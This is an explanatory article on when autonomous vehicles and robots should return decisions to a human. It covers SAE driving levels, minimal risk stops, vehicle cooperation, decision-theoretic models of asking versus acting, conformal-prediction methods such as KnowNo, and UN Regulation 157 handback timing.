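# When autonomous vehicles and robots should call on a human, and when they can decide together

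## What it means to return a human to the loop

Autonomous vehicles and robots sense their surroundings, choose what to do and do it, for long stretches without commands from a person. Sooner or later, a machine meets something outside the conditions it was designed for, or something within them that its software cannot resolve. Returning a human to the loop means giving a person back some or all of the decision at that point. The person may take over all the driving or only answer a yes-or-no question about one object on the road. Other machines nearby may also be able to help, if they have information that the stuck machine lacks.

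A driverless taxi is on a street with one lane in each direction, and roadworkers have closed its lane with cones. It can only get past by crossing the centre line into the oncoming lane. A worker beside the cones is waving, perhaps at the taxi. The taxi can decide on its own to cross when the gap in traffic looks long enough, or it can stop and wait. It can ask a distant person for a judgement while its software keeps driving, which engineers call remote assistance. It can hand over control to someone in the driver's seat, if there is one, or to a remote driver who steers and brakes. It can also consult other machines, such as a car that has just passed the roadworks, a roadside unit there, or an oncoming van that needs the same stretch of road.

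SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles, describes almost the same case in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. A driverless vehicle reaches unannounced roadworks and signals that it cannot proceed. A distant person supplies a new path, and the vehicle drives it by itself. Because the software never stops driving, this is not a handback, the return of control from a machine to a person. People often use "human in the loop" for both arrangements, although they require very different things of the human. Someone who interprets a worker's wave needs a good view and a little time, while someone who takes the wheel also needs to know how fast the car is going, what is behind it and how it handles.

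### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a machine repeats as it moves. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot carry out an action until that person decides. A person is on the loop when the machine acts on its own but the person watches and can intervene. People are out of the loop when nobody is deciding or watching.

With a human in the loop, the taxi waits at the cones until someone approves the crossing. With a human on the loop, the taxi starts to cross and a supervisor can stop it. With people out of the loop, the taxi crosses, and the company learns about it from the vehicle's records, if at all.

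Approval and supervision differ in practice when the person does nothing. A taxi that needs approval does not cross without a reply, so its designers must choose a default action for when no answer comes. Under supervision, the taxi proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes, and it cannot easily distinguish a satisfied supervisor from one who is looking at a phone. How well supervision protects people therefore depends on the supervisor's attention and on how much time passes between a visible mistake and the harm. A person who could easily stop a slow delivery robot may not be able to stop a car on a motorway in time.

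A human is in or out of the loop for a particular decision, not for a whole machine. During one trip, a remote worker may be out of the loop while the taxi keeps its lane and in the loop for the thirty seconds it takes to decide whether the taxi should cross the centre line.

### Who must respond at the limit

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels matter here because they specify who has to respond when the system reaches its limit.

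At Levels 0 to 2, the human in the loop is the driver. Level 0 has no driving automation, Level 1 supports steering or speed, and Level 2 supports both, but the driver supervises throughout and must step in without waiting for an alert. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, summarizes the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. That person must still resume driving after a takeover request, the vehicle's signal to do so ("request to intervene" in J3016), or after an obvious malfunction such as a burst tyre. SAE International calls the required state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring by comparing it to hearing a fire alarm, which doesn't require watching the alarm. After a takeover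 request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds.

At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help, at Level 4 under defined conditions and at Level 5 wherever a human could drive. Some of these vehicles let a passenger take over, but nobody in the cabin has a duty to. The driverless taxi is a Level 4 vehicle, so the remote assistant at the cones helps it continue its trip but is not needed to keep it safe. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), revised in September, makes this division clearer. Its short descriptions of the levels list human driving as "needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction" at Level 3 and "not needed to mitigate risk" at Level 4.

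A Level 2 driver is on the loop. A Level 3 driver is out of the loop but on call, which is arguably the hardest case to design for. Level 3 is also rare on the road. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own from the S-Class and EQS. These systems are expensive, demand for them is weak, they operate only in narrow conditions, and the manufacturer is liable while they are driving.

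The levels describe roles, so they show whose job it is to respond but not whether that person will be awake, looking up or able to do it. SAE points out in both editions that a driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 system controls the speed still has the role of driver.

### The edge of the system, and stopping there

The "defined conditions" in these levels are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a system designed only for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Roadworks are outside that system's domain. In the remote assistance example, they are inside the vehicle's domain, but it still cannot find a way round them. A machine can therefore get stuck because conditions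 are outside its domain or because it cannot handle a situation inside it, and checking a list of permitted conditions detects only the first problem.

Even the limit of a system's operating conditions is less sharp than the definition suggests. SAE describes a Level 3 highway system that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its map and following the car ahead. When they fade again for longer, it issues a takeover request. The lane-line requirement is the same both times, but the system's assessment of whether it can keep driving changes, and J3016 leaves that assessment to the system.

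If the vehicle can neither continue nor hand over control, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to do this by itself. A Level 3 system may be able to do it in some places, such as where the lane has a clear shoulder, but does not have to be able to do it everywhere. If the person in the seat never responds to a takeover request, some vehicles have an additional function that brings them to a controlled stop in their current path.

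A minimal risk condition can still be dangerous, since a stopped vehicle can be a hazard. Other drivers may run into it or swerve round it into oncoming traffic, and it may block an ambulance. J3016 still allows the condition to be a halt in the vehicle's current path, as well as a longer manoeuvre out of the traffic. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, says the right choice depends on the domain and the fault. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might do best to halt at once.

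A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) treats the term as ambiguous for this reason and proposes a hierarchy of stopping places. It runs from stopping in place or in an active lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. That seems the right approach, because where a vehicle stops matters as well as whether it stops. The timing also matters for the taxi. Waiting behind the cones is a nuisance, but if the taxi becomes unsure halfway across the centre line, it will be stopped in front of oncoming traffic, so it needs to decide whether to ask a human before it starts to cross.

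### Three things called collective decision making

Writers use "collective decision making" for at least three activities in which machines consult one another, and each can fail in a different way.

One option is for vehicles to share information. A car that has just passed the roadworks sends the taxi the position of the cones and of the clear road beyond them. The taxi still decides alone, but with better evidence. The danger is that the report could be false, late or matched to the wrong location.

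Even if the taxi and the oncoming van have exactly the same information about the street, they may collide because both are trying to use the same gap. To coordinate their actions, they need to agree on which goes first, and the danger is that each acts on a different version of that agreement.

Machines can also combine judgements. Suppose three cars have seen the worker's wave from different angles, and each estimates whether the wave means "come through". A vote or a weighted average turns the three estimates into one. This helps if the cars make different mistakes. If all three run the same software, they may misread the gesture in the same way. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault or blind spot makes several machines fail together. Their agreement would then add very little evidence, even though it would look like confirmation.

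Coordination also does not ensure that the vehicles' information is correct. For example, two vehicles can follow a plan perfectly even though it relies on a false report that the lane is clear.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), known as J3216, is the standard vocabulary for cooperation between road users. It covers communication between vehicles, roadside equipment and devices that pedestrians or cyclists carry. Engineers call these radio messages V2X, for "vehicle to everything". J3216 has four classes of cooperation. The crosswalk example below comes from Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation*, an entry in a European glossary, and the directed merge example comes from SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024).

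| Class | What a participant sends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, status-sharing | Its present state, or what it senses | Roadside equipment informs nearby vehicles that a pedestrian is approaching a crosswalk |
| B, intent-sharing | What it plans to do | A vehicle sends the path it is about to take |
| C, agreement-seeking | A proposed plan for the others to settle | Vehicles arrange a merge among themselves |
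| D, prescriptive | An instruction for the receiver to follow | Roadside infrastructure directs vehicles through a merge |

Classes A and B are forms of information sharing, while C and D coordinate actions. In the Class C merge, the vehicles agree on a plan together, whereas in the Class D merge an outside authority gives them one. A vehicle follows Class D instructions only in the circumstances its designers prepared it for. SAE's directed merge also uses other classes, since it relies on status-sharing or agreement-seeking messages among the merging vehicles. A vehicle could compute a vote from Class A reports, but J3216 has no class for combining judgements, because it classifies how vehicles cooperate and not how they weigh conflicting opinions.

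SAE International adds that nothing in J3216 should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. At the cones, the van may have no radio and the roadworks may have no roadside unit, so the taxi must still be able to act acceptably when no message arrives.

### Where the problem comes from

The human side of the problem is much older than driverless cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described it in industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to remove him, but they automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the emergencies, and little support for doing them.

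Two jobs typically remain, taking over when something fails and watching for the failure. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. People also have more trouble recalling knowledge they rarely use. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the person needs more skill than usual.

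The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time, and if they must act quickly, they do so with minimal information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper difficulty is that people cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if designers installed it because it decides faster and on more evidence than a person can. They can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

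People remember the paper for the resulting irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training the people who stand by.

For Bainbridge, whether a person should take over depends on how easily the system can shut down and how quickly a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and has only minor consequences, she wrote, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot do that, so someone or something must stabilise it. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Cars fall between these cases because they can stop, unlike an aircraft, but the consequences of stopping are not always minor.

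Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies and on practice in plants. It contains no experiment on driving, and its time scales do not apply directly to driving. A driver presumably needs far less than a quarter of an hour to take in a street, but also has far less time available. The mechanism still applies, because the machine deprives people of the practice and the up-to-date knowledge of the situation that they will need when it fails.

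Three decades later, the question had become part of the research agenda for artificial intelligence. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* published in 2015, listed control as one of four areas of work on robust systems, alongside verification, validity and security. It suggested a human in the loop or a human on the loop as possible ways to keep meaningful control over vehicles and weapons, and described automated vehicles as a test-bed for the transfer of control. It called for research on "identifying situations where control should be transferred" and on how to apply human judgement efficiently to the decisions where it matters most. The passage is two short paragraphs in a long list of priorities, and it offers no method for doing either.

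## Deciding when a machine should ask a person

Decision theory offers a starting point for working out when a machine should ask a person. It compares the expected loss if the machine acts alone with the expected loss if it asks.

### Weighing an answer against its cost

Suppose the taxi at the cones has to judge whether it can cross the centre line safely. Let p_m be the machine's chance of getting this wrong and L the loss if it does. The expected loss from acting alone is then p_m × L.

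If the taxi asks a remote assistant, a mistake is still possible, with probability p_h. The question also has a fixed cost, a, for the assistant's time and the interruption. Every minute until the answer arrives costs a further w, for the passenger's delay and the traffic behind. With a wait of t minutes, the expected loss from asking is p_h × L + a + w × t. The taxi should ask when this is the smaller of the two losses, which means when

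(p_m − p_h) × L > a + w × t

The left side is the value of the answer and the right side is its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi is wrong 2% of the time and the assistant 0.5%, and that an error costs 10,000 dollars, asking costs 5 dollars and each minute of waiting costs 20 dollars. The answer is then worth (0.02 − 0.005) × 10,000 = 150 dollars. Subtracting the 5 dollars for asking leaves 145 dollars, which covers 7.25 minutes of waiting. If the expected wait is longer, the taxi should decide alone.

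Changing one number at a time shows how sensitive the result is.

| What changes | Value of the answer (dollars) | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 7.25 minutes |
| The assistant's chance of error rises to 1.5% | 50 | 2.25 minutes |
| The loss from an error falls to 1,000 dollars | 15 | 30 seconds |
| The taxi is halfway across the centre line, where a minute's wait costs 2,000 dollars | 150 | About 4 seconds |
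| The taxi estimates its own chance of error at 0.5% | 0 | It should not ask |

Four seconds is hardly enough for a distant person to look at the scene.

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for a machine to ask a person. A delivery robot may be unable to tell which of two doormats a customer prefers, but a wrong guess would do little harm. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes earlier systems that handed decisions to a person whenever uncertainty was high, and others that did so whenever a mistake could cause serious harm. Neither rule accounts for whether the person would decide better or answer in time.

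A person does not always decide better than the machine. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) points to disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made a team of software agents perform worse. If the person is more likely to err than the machine (p_h > p_m), the left side of the inequality is negative, and asking is not worthwhile even if it takes no time or effort. p_h also depends on how long the person has to answer. Bainbridge's operators needed time to build up a picture of the plant, and a remote assistant who answers within five seconds will presumably make more mistakes than one who takes thirty.

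The inequality also uses a single L for every mistake. Staying behind the cones when the road is clear does far less harm than crossing in front of a van, so a designer would have to account separately for the probability and harm of each kind of error.

### How long to wait for a reply

A human assistant may answer in ten seconds, in ten minutes or never, especially when other machines are waiting for the same person. A machine that asks for help therefore also needs a time limit, after which it takes its default action.

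Scerri and colleagues derived the expected value of asking a person, waiting until time T and then letting the machine decide. In slightly simplified notation, it is

U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [q_h − W(t)] dt + S(T) [q_m − W(T)]

Here f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by T. W(t) is the total loss from waiting until t. q_h and q_m are the expected quality of the person's decision and the machine's. The integral covers replies that arrive by T, and the last term covers the cases in which none arrives and the machine has to decide.

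The best T comes from differentiating this expression. If the quality of both decisions stays constant over time, the derivative is

U′(T) = f(T) (q_h − q_m) − S(T) W′(T)

Setting it to zero and dividing by S(T) gives

[f(T) / S(T)] × (q_h − q_m) = W′(T)

The fraction f(T)/S(T) is the person's momentary response rate, the chance per minute that they reply now, given that they haven't replied yet. The difference q_h − q_m is the gain from their answer, and W′(T) is the rate at which the loss from waiting grows. If the machine waits another second, it has a small chance of receiving the gain and is certain to incur more loss. It should keep waiting until the response rate times the gain falls to W′(T).

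For the taxi, the gain is 150 dollars and waiting costs 20 dollars a minute, so waiting is worthwhile while the response rate is above 20/150, or about 0.13 responses a minute. The 5-dollar cost of asking no longer matters because the taxi has already spent it.

If the assistant replies at a constant rate of 0.2 a minute, an average wait of five minutes, neither side of the equation changes over time. So a taxi that was right to wait at the start is still right to wait an hour later. Scerri and colleagues also conclude that a machine should leave the decision with the person indefinitely if the response rate is constant and waiting costs do not accelerate.

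On a street, the cost of waiting probably does accelerate. Suppose a queue forms behind the taxi, and the cost starts at 20 dollars a minute and rises by 2 dollars a minute every minute. The response rate times the gain is 0.2 × 150 = 30 dollars a minute. The cost reaches that level after five minutes, and the taxi should then take its default action.

The response rate can also fall, because silence is evidence that nobody is there. Suppose that nine times in ten the question reaches an assistant who replies after a minute on average, and one time in ten it gets lost. At first a reply seems very likely. After four minutes without one, the question has probably been lost, and the response rate drops below 0.13, even though each minute of waiting does no more harm than before.

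Nobody can answer a question in the first second, so the response rate starts at zero, and a machine that applied the equation mechanically would stop waiting at once. It should instead stop when the left side falls below the right after having been above it, and the designer must also check that waiting until then is better than not asking at all. If the machine's own decision is likely to improve while it waits, for example because traffic is thinning out, the rate of improvement should be added to the left side.

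A machine can also make waiting less harmful. Scerri and colleagues let their agents change a plan to gain time, though the change has a downside. The taxi could similarly pull in where it blocks nobody before it asks. In their model, gaining time is most useful when the person's chance of replying is neither very low nor very high. If it is very low, the extra time will probably bring no answer, and if it is very high, the answer will come soon anyway.

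### What happened to the Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed this model after a simpler rule had failed in use. Their system, Electric Elves, helped a research group at the University of Southern California run its meetings. Each user had a software agent, Friday, which tracked the user's location and could reschedule meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. Its hardest regular task was predicting whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user's own prediction was generally better than Friday's, but constant questions were a nuisance, and colleagues were kept waiting when a question went unanswered.

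At first, Friday learned from examples using two decision trees, which are branching sets of rules that a program extracts from past cases. One predicted what the user would want, and the other predicted whether the user would want to be asked. When Friday asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and meetings stalled. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own.

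That helped in testing, but around-the-clock use produced what the authors call dramatic failures. One Friday agent wrongly cancelled its user's meeting with the division director. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

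Under the model, a fixed time limit fails because the benefit of waiting for the user varies. Waiting five minutes and then guessing works well when Friday's guess is nearly as good as the user's answer, but badly when the user's answer is ten times better. Reply times also varied widely. Users took about five minutes at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk.

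The researchers replaced the trees with a Markov decision process, a model that lists possible situations, the actions available in each, and the likely results and penalties of those actions, then computes the best action for every situation. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 possible situations. In the authors' calculations for a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting forever scored −277, and asking and then acting scored 41.9. For a large meeting where the user was away from the department and had only a passive role, asking first scored no better than acting at once. The −277 score depends heavily on the authors' assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, but the ranking of the options is plausible.

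Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier catastrophic mistakes, and that its remaining errors were mostly asking a few minutes too early. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the designers were among the users and compared the new version only with its predecessor. Some users also adapted to the software, arriving a minute or two early in case their agent treated them as late and moved the meeting.

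In one result, raising the stakes eventually made the machine ask less often, contrary to intuition. As the penalty for rescheduling rose in the model, the number of situations in which Friday asked went up and then came down. Friday could safely reschedule on its own when the penalty was low and confidently rule rescheduling out when it was very high, so questions were most useful in between. Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect, because at high values Friday could not wait for an answer.

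Some decisions don't need such elaborate calculation. Conditions barely varied in the auctions the agents ran to choose a presenter, and three lines of code that asked and then acted closed them at nearly the same times as the full model did. The need for the full model depends on whether the chance of a reply and the harm from delay change from one decision to the next.

Response rates and the harm from delay change constantly for a taxi, and much faster than in an office. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) extended the approach to a large number of uncrewed aircraft and a few people, but reported only initial results. Schurr and colleagues later criticised earlier work of this kind for not handling time-critical settings. The waiting rule is the same over seconds as over hours, but response rates and estimates of harm from an office do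 not apply on a road.

### How a robot can estimate its own doubt

All of this requires an accurate estimate of p_m, the machine's own chance of error. Many recent robots plan with a large language model, a program trained on text to predict the next word. These models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so their raw confidence scores are not reliable probabilities.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this by measuring how the scores relate to correct answers. A person might tell a kitchen robot using their system, KnowNo, to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for an option not on the list. The model then scores the five letters by how likely each is to be the right answer.

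KnowNo processes those scores with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers with a chosen error rate.

1. The researchers collect a calibration set of 400 example situations and label the correct option in each, which takes them between an hour and a half and four hours.
2. For each example, they subtract the model's score for the correct option from 1. A large result means that the model badly underrated the truth.
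3. They sort the 400 results and choose a threshold. For a target of 85%, it is the 341st smallest, because 85% of 401, rounded up, is 341.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose own result, 1 minus its score, is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, it keeps every option with a score of at least 0.2.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

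The plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.3, so both stay in the set, and the robot asks which one the person meant.

The guarantee depends on how the results rank. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 401. It therefore falls at or below the threshold at least 85% of the time, and when it does, the correct option is in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A worse model leaves more options in the set, so the machine asks a person more often. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds for a given calibration set with 99% probability. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score in the sequence.

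Even when the set contains a correct option, the robot will complete the task only if the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the person answers correctly. (KnowNo also allows another machine to answer.) The trials on real robots show how much these conditions matter.

| Trial | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
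|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting toy food, no help | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

Human help roughly doubled the success rate in sorting and raised it by half in the kitchen. A rival method, which added options until their combined scores reached a fixed total, had about the same success but asked for help in 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen trials. KnowNo therefore asked less often, but a robot that asks at some point in 92% of its trials is still far from independent. In the kitchen, the plans met the target, but the completed tasks fell short because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

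These results are from 2023, and the language models used are now several generations old. A better model should reduce the number of questions, but the guarantee would still cover only the average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks. In the kitchen trials, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted without asking in 33% of cases. If all the wrong plans fell among those cases, the robot would have been wrong in 39% of the decisions it took alone. The guarantee does not rule this out, and the inequality requires a reliable p_m for the decisions a machine takes alone.

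KnowNo also leaves out most of the other terms in the inequality. Its user chooses one error rate, and an error counts the same whether the robot picks the wrong snack or heats a metal bowl. The robot decides whether to ask without considering how long it will wait for an answer or how much the delay matters. A designer could account for these factors by setting different error rates for different kinds of action, with a much lower rate for dangerous ones.

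### From choosing a plan to moving an arm

More recent work tries to account for the robot's physical ability when estimating its uncertainty. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system, UPS, for a robot arm that learned its movements from demonstrations. The arm's software proposes ten movements, and a second program predicts what the cameras would see after each. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes the predicted outcomes, then scores them and a "none of the above" option against the instruction.

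Conformal prediction then selects the plausible options, much as in KnowNo. If a single movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm by hand and later learns from the correction. KnowNo asked people only to choose, whereas UPS distinguishes cases where it is unclear what the person wants from cases where that is clear but the robot can't do it.

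A model can be confident even when a request is ambiguous, as one of the researchers' examples shows. A user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements go to the right-hand hole. When queried directly, the model confidently chooses that hole. UPS instead makes the model list what the user might mean and score the movements under each meaning. Because the user may be left-handed, the model then gives "none of the above" a substantial share of the probability. When the researchers simply told the model to reason step by step before answering, it often treated even clear requests as ambiguous, and in some settings the robot asked for help nearly every time.

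Yuan and colleagues calibrated UPS on 80 situations with a target of 85%, and it reached that target on 40 test situations for each task. With ambiguous instructions, asking for clarification raised the success rate by 15% over a similar system without calibrated doubt, although each comparison used only 20 trials. In a task with a cup, people intervened in 6% of the robot's steps with UPS, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several versions of its software disagreed. The researchers counted a spoken question as a single step of intervention, which favours the system that relies most on questions and amounts to assuming a small a in the inequality.

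Some newer robots never produce a list of plans. They use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Its mistakes often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts further off target with each movement. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) argue that KnowNo therefore does not transfer directly to such models. They trained a small network to recognise patterns of uncertainty in the stream of commands and compared the network with a conformal threshold.

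In episodes that ended in failure, the conformal threshold called for help in 12% of steps and the trained network in 47%. In successful episodes, where help was unnecessary, the figures were 3% and 5%. The network's advantage came from labour-intensive training data, because an expert had to judge at every step whether the robot needed help, and the authors concede that this judgement is subjective. A version that learned only from whether each episode succeeded called for help in 11% of steps in failing episodes, no better than the threshold. Although the expert-trained network called more often, it did not clearly call sooner. It first asked for help after 5.6 steps on average and the threshold after 6.9, a difference within the variation between test runs.

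Other systems use conformal prediction to detect that a movement is going wrong. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates its threshold on successful runs, which limits the chance that the robot flags a successful run as a failure and asks a person for help unnecessarily. This guarantee does not limit how many failures the robot misses, and missed failures matter more if the robot is asking in order to prevent an accident.

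Even this guarantee requires a fair amount of data. In the real-robot trials of *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), each calibration set contained only 12 to 14 successful runs, so no threshold could guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 7%. By the same argument about rank, a new successful run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all n calibration runs, which is 1 in 13 for 12 runs and 1 in 15 for 14. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take 99 successful runs, and a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999.

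Researchers are now also applying the method to indoor navigation. *CPNav* (2026) uses conformal sets to govern how a robot navigates while searching for an object in an unfamiliar place. Earlier systems mostly used uncertainty to decide when to stop searching.

### Hazards that raise no doubt

Conformal prediction assumes that new situations resemble the calibration examples, but a robot's surroundings and parts change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector for a two-armed robot, lists hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the environment and in operators' behaviour as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in use. A driverless taxi's first winter or a new style of traffic cone could have the same effect. The software would still report an error rate of, say, 15% after the true rate had changed.

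How much a change in conditions affects a warning system depends on what its calibration data left out. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* describes a 2025 test of a system designed to miss 5% of failures. When the calibration data included no runs that started in the upper half of a room, the miss rate rose sharply as such runs became more common. When a quarter or half of the calibration runs started there, the miss rate stayed near 5% even as the mix of starting points changed. A change in how often familiar dangers occur therefore seems manageable, but a danger missing from the data is a much bigger problem.

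Designers can broaden the data by altering scenes. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a failure detector on altered scenes and finds that this can make it more reliable when conditions change. But people have to think of the alterations, so the hazards they don't anticipate are the most likely to be missing from the data.

The ask-or-act inequality fails in the same way, because the taxi can only use its own estimate of p_m. If it misreads the worker's wave and estimates its chance of error at 0.5% when the true figure is 10%, an answer would be worth 950 dollars, but the taxi calculates the value as zero and crosses. In the kitchen, if the vision software labels the metal bowl as plastic, the language model may treat the bowl as safe to choose. More careful reasoning about when to ask does not help if the calculation leaves out the hazard.

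One partial remedy is to make some questions compulsory. Users of Electric Elves could forbid their agents to act alone in particular circumstances, such as the last five minutes before a meeting, whatever the model recommended. A taxi company could require a person's approval before any crossing of the centre line at roadworks. The taxi would then ask regardless of its confidence, although some questions would be unnecessary. But it must still recognise that it is at roadworks, and it will not ask if it mistakes a closed freeway for an open one.

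## Handing control to the driver in the seat

Unlike the taxi at the cones, a Level 3 car has a driver in its seat who can take back control. Suppose one is travelling along a motorway at 130 km/h while its driver watches a film on the car's screen, and roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The car has recognised the roadworks but cannot drive through them, so it has to get the driver to stop watching and take the wheel before it reaches the cones.

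*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

### From the film to the wheel

A handback runs roughly as follows, with the regulation governing the car's part in it.

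1. The car detects a limit. If it knows about the event in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. If the event is unexpected, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, it must issue the request on detecting it.
2. The car issues the request and switches off the film. It keeps driving and may slow down, but it should stop only if the situation requires it. After 4 seconds at the latest, it must make the warning more insistent.
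3. The driver looks up at the road.
4. The driver puts their hands on the wheel and a foot by the pedals.
5. The driver works out which lane is closed, how fast the car is going and what is alongside or behind it.
6. The driver steers or brakes and brings the car under steady control.
7. The system switches off, which confirms the handback. The driver can press a button, provided the car makes sure that they have hold of the steering, or can simply steer. Braking or accelerating also works if the driver is holding the wheel.
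8. If the driver does not switch the system off, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which is an automatic stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once.

Drivers do not always follow this order. A startled driver can grab the wheel and switch the system off before looking in the mirrors. A car can detect hands gripping the wheel far more easily than it can tell whether the driver understands the traffic.

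The car must also check that the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. If a driver falls asleep just after giving those signs, the system could therefore keep driving for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

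### Ten seconds at motorway speed

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres a second, so it travels about 361 metres in 10 seconds. The regulation sets a target of braking at no more than 4 m/s² during the automatic stop. Braking at that limit from 130 km/h takes 9 seconds and another 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres. The figures in the table are for a car that holds its speed until it starts to brake.

| Speed | Distance in 4 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total from request to standstill |
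|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A motorway exit is at a known distance, so the car can ask the driver to take over more than 524 metres ahead. Roadworks may allow much less warning. If the car's sensors first recognise the cones at 250 metres, it would reach them in just under 7 seconds at full speed. To stop before the cones by braking at 4 m/s², it would have to start braking within about 2.4 seconds, while it is still calling the driver.

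The regulation makes the car responsible for avoiding an imminent collision, with full braking if necessary. This fits Bainbridge's advice that a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response. The driver takes over the rest of the journey, and a handback has failed if it relies on the driver to prevent a crash in the next few seconds.

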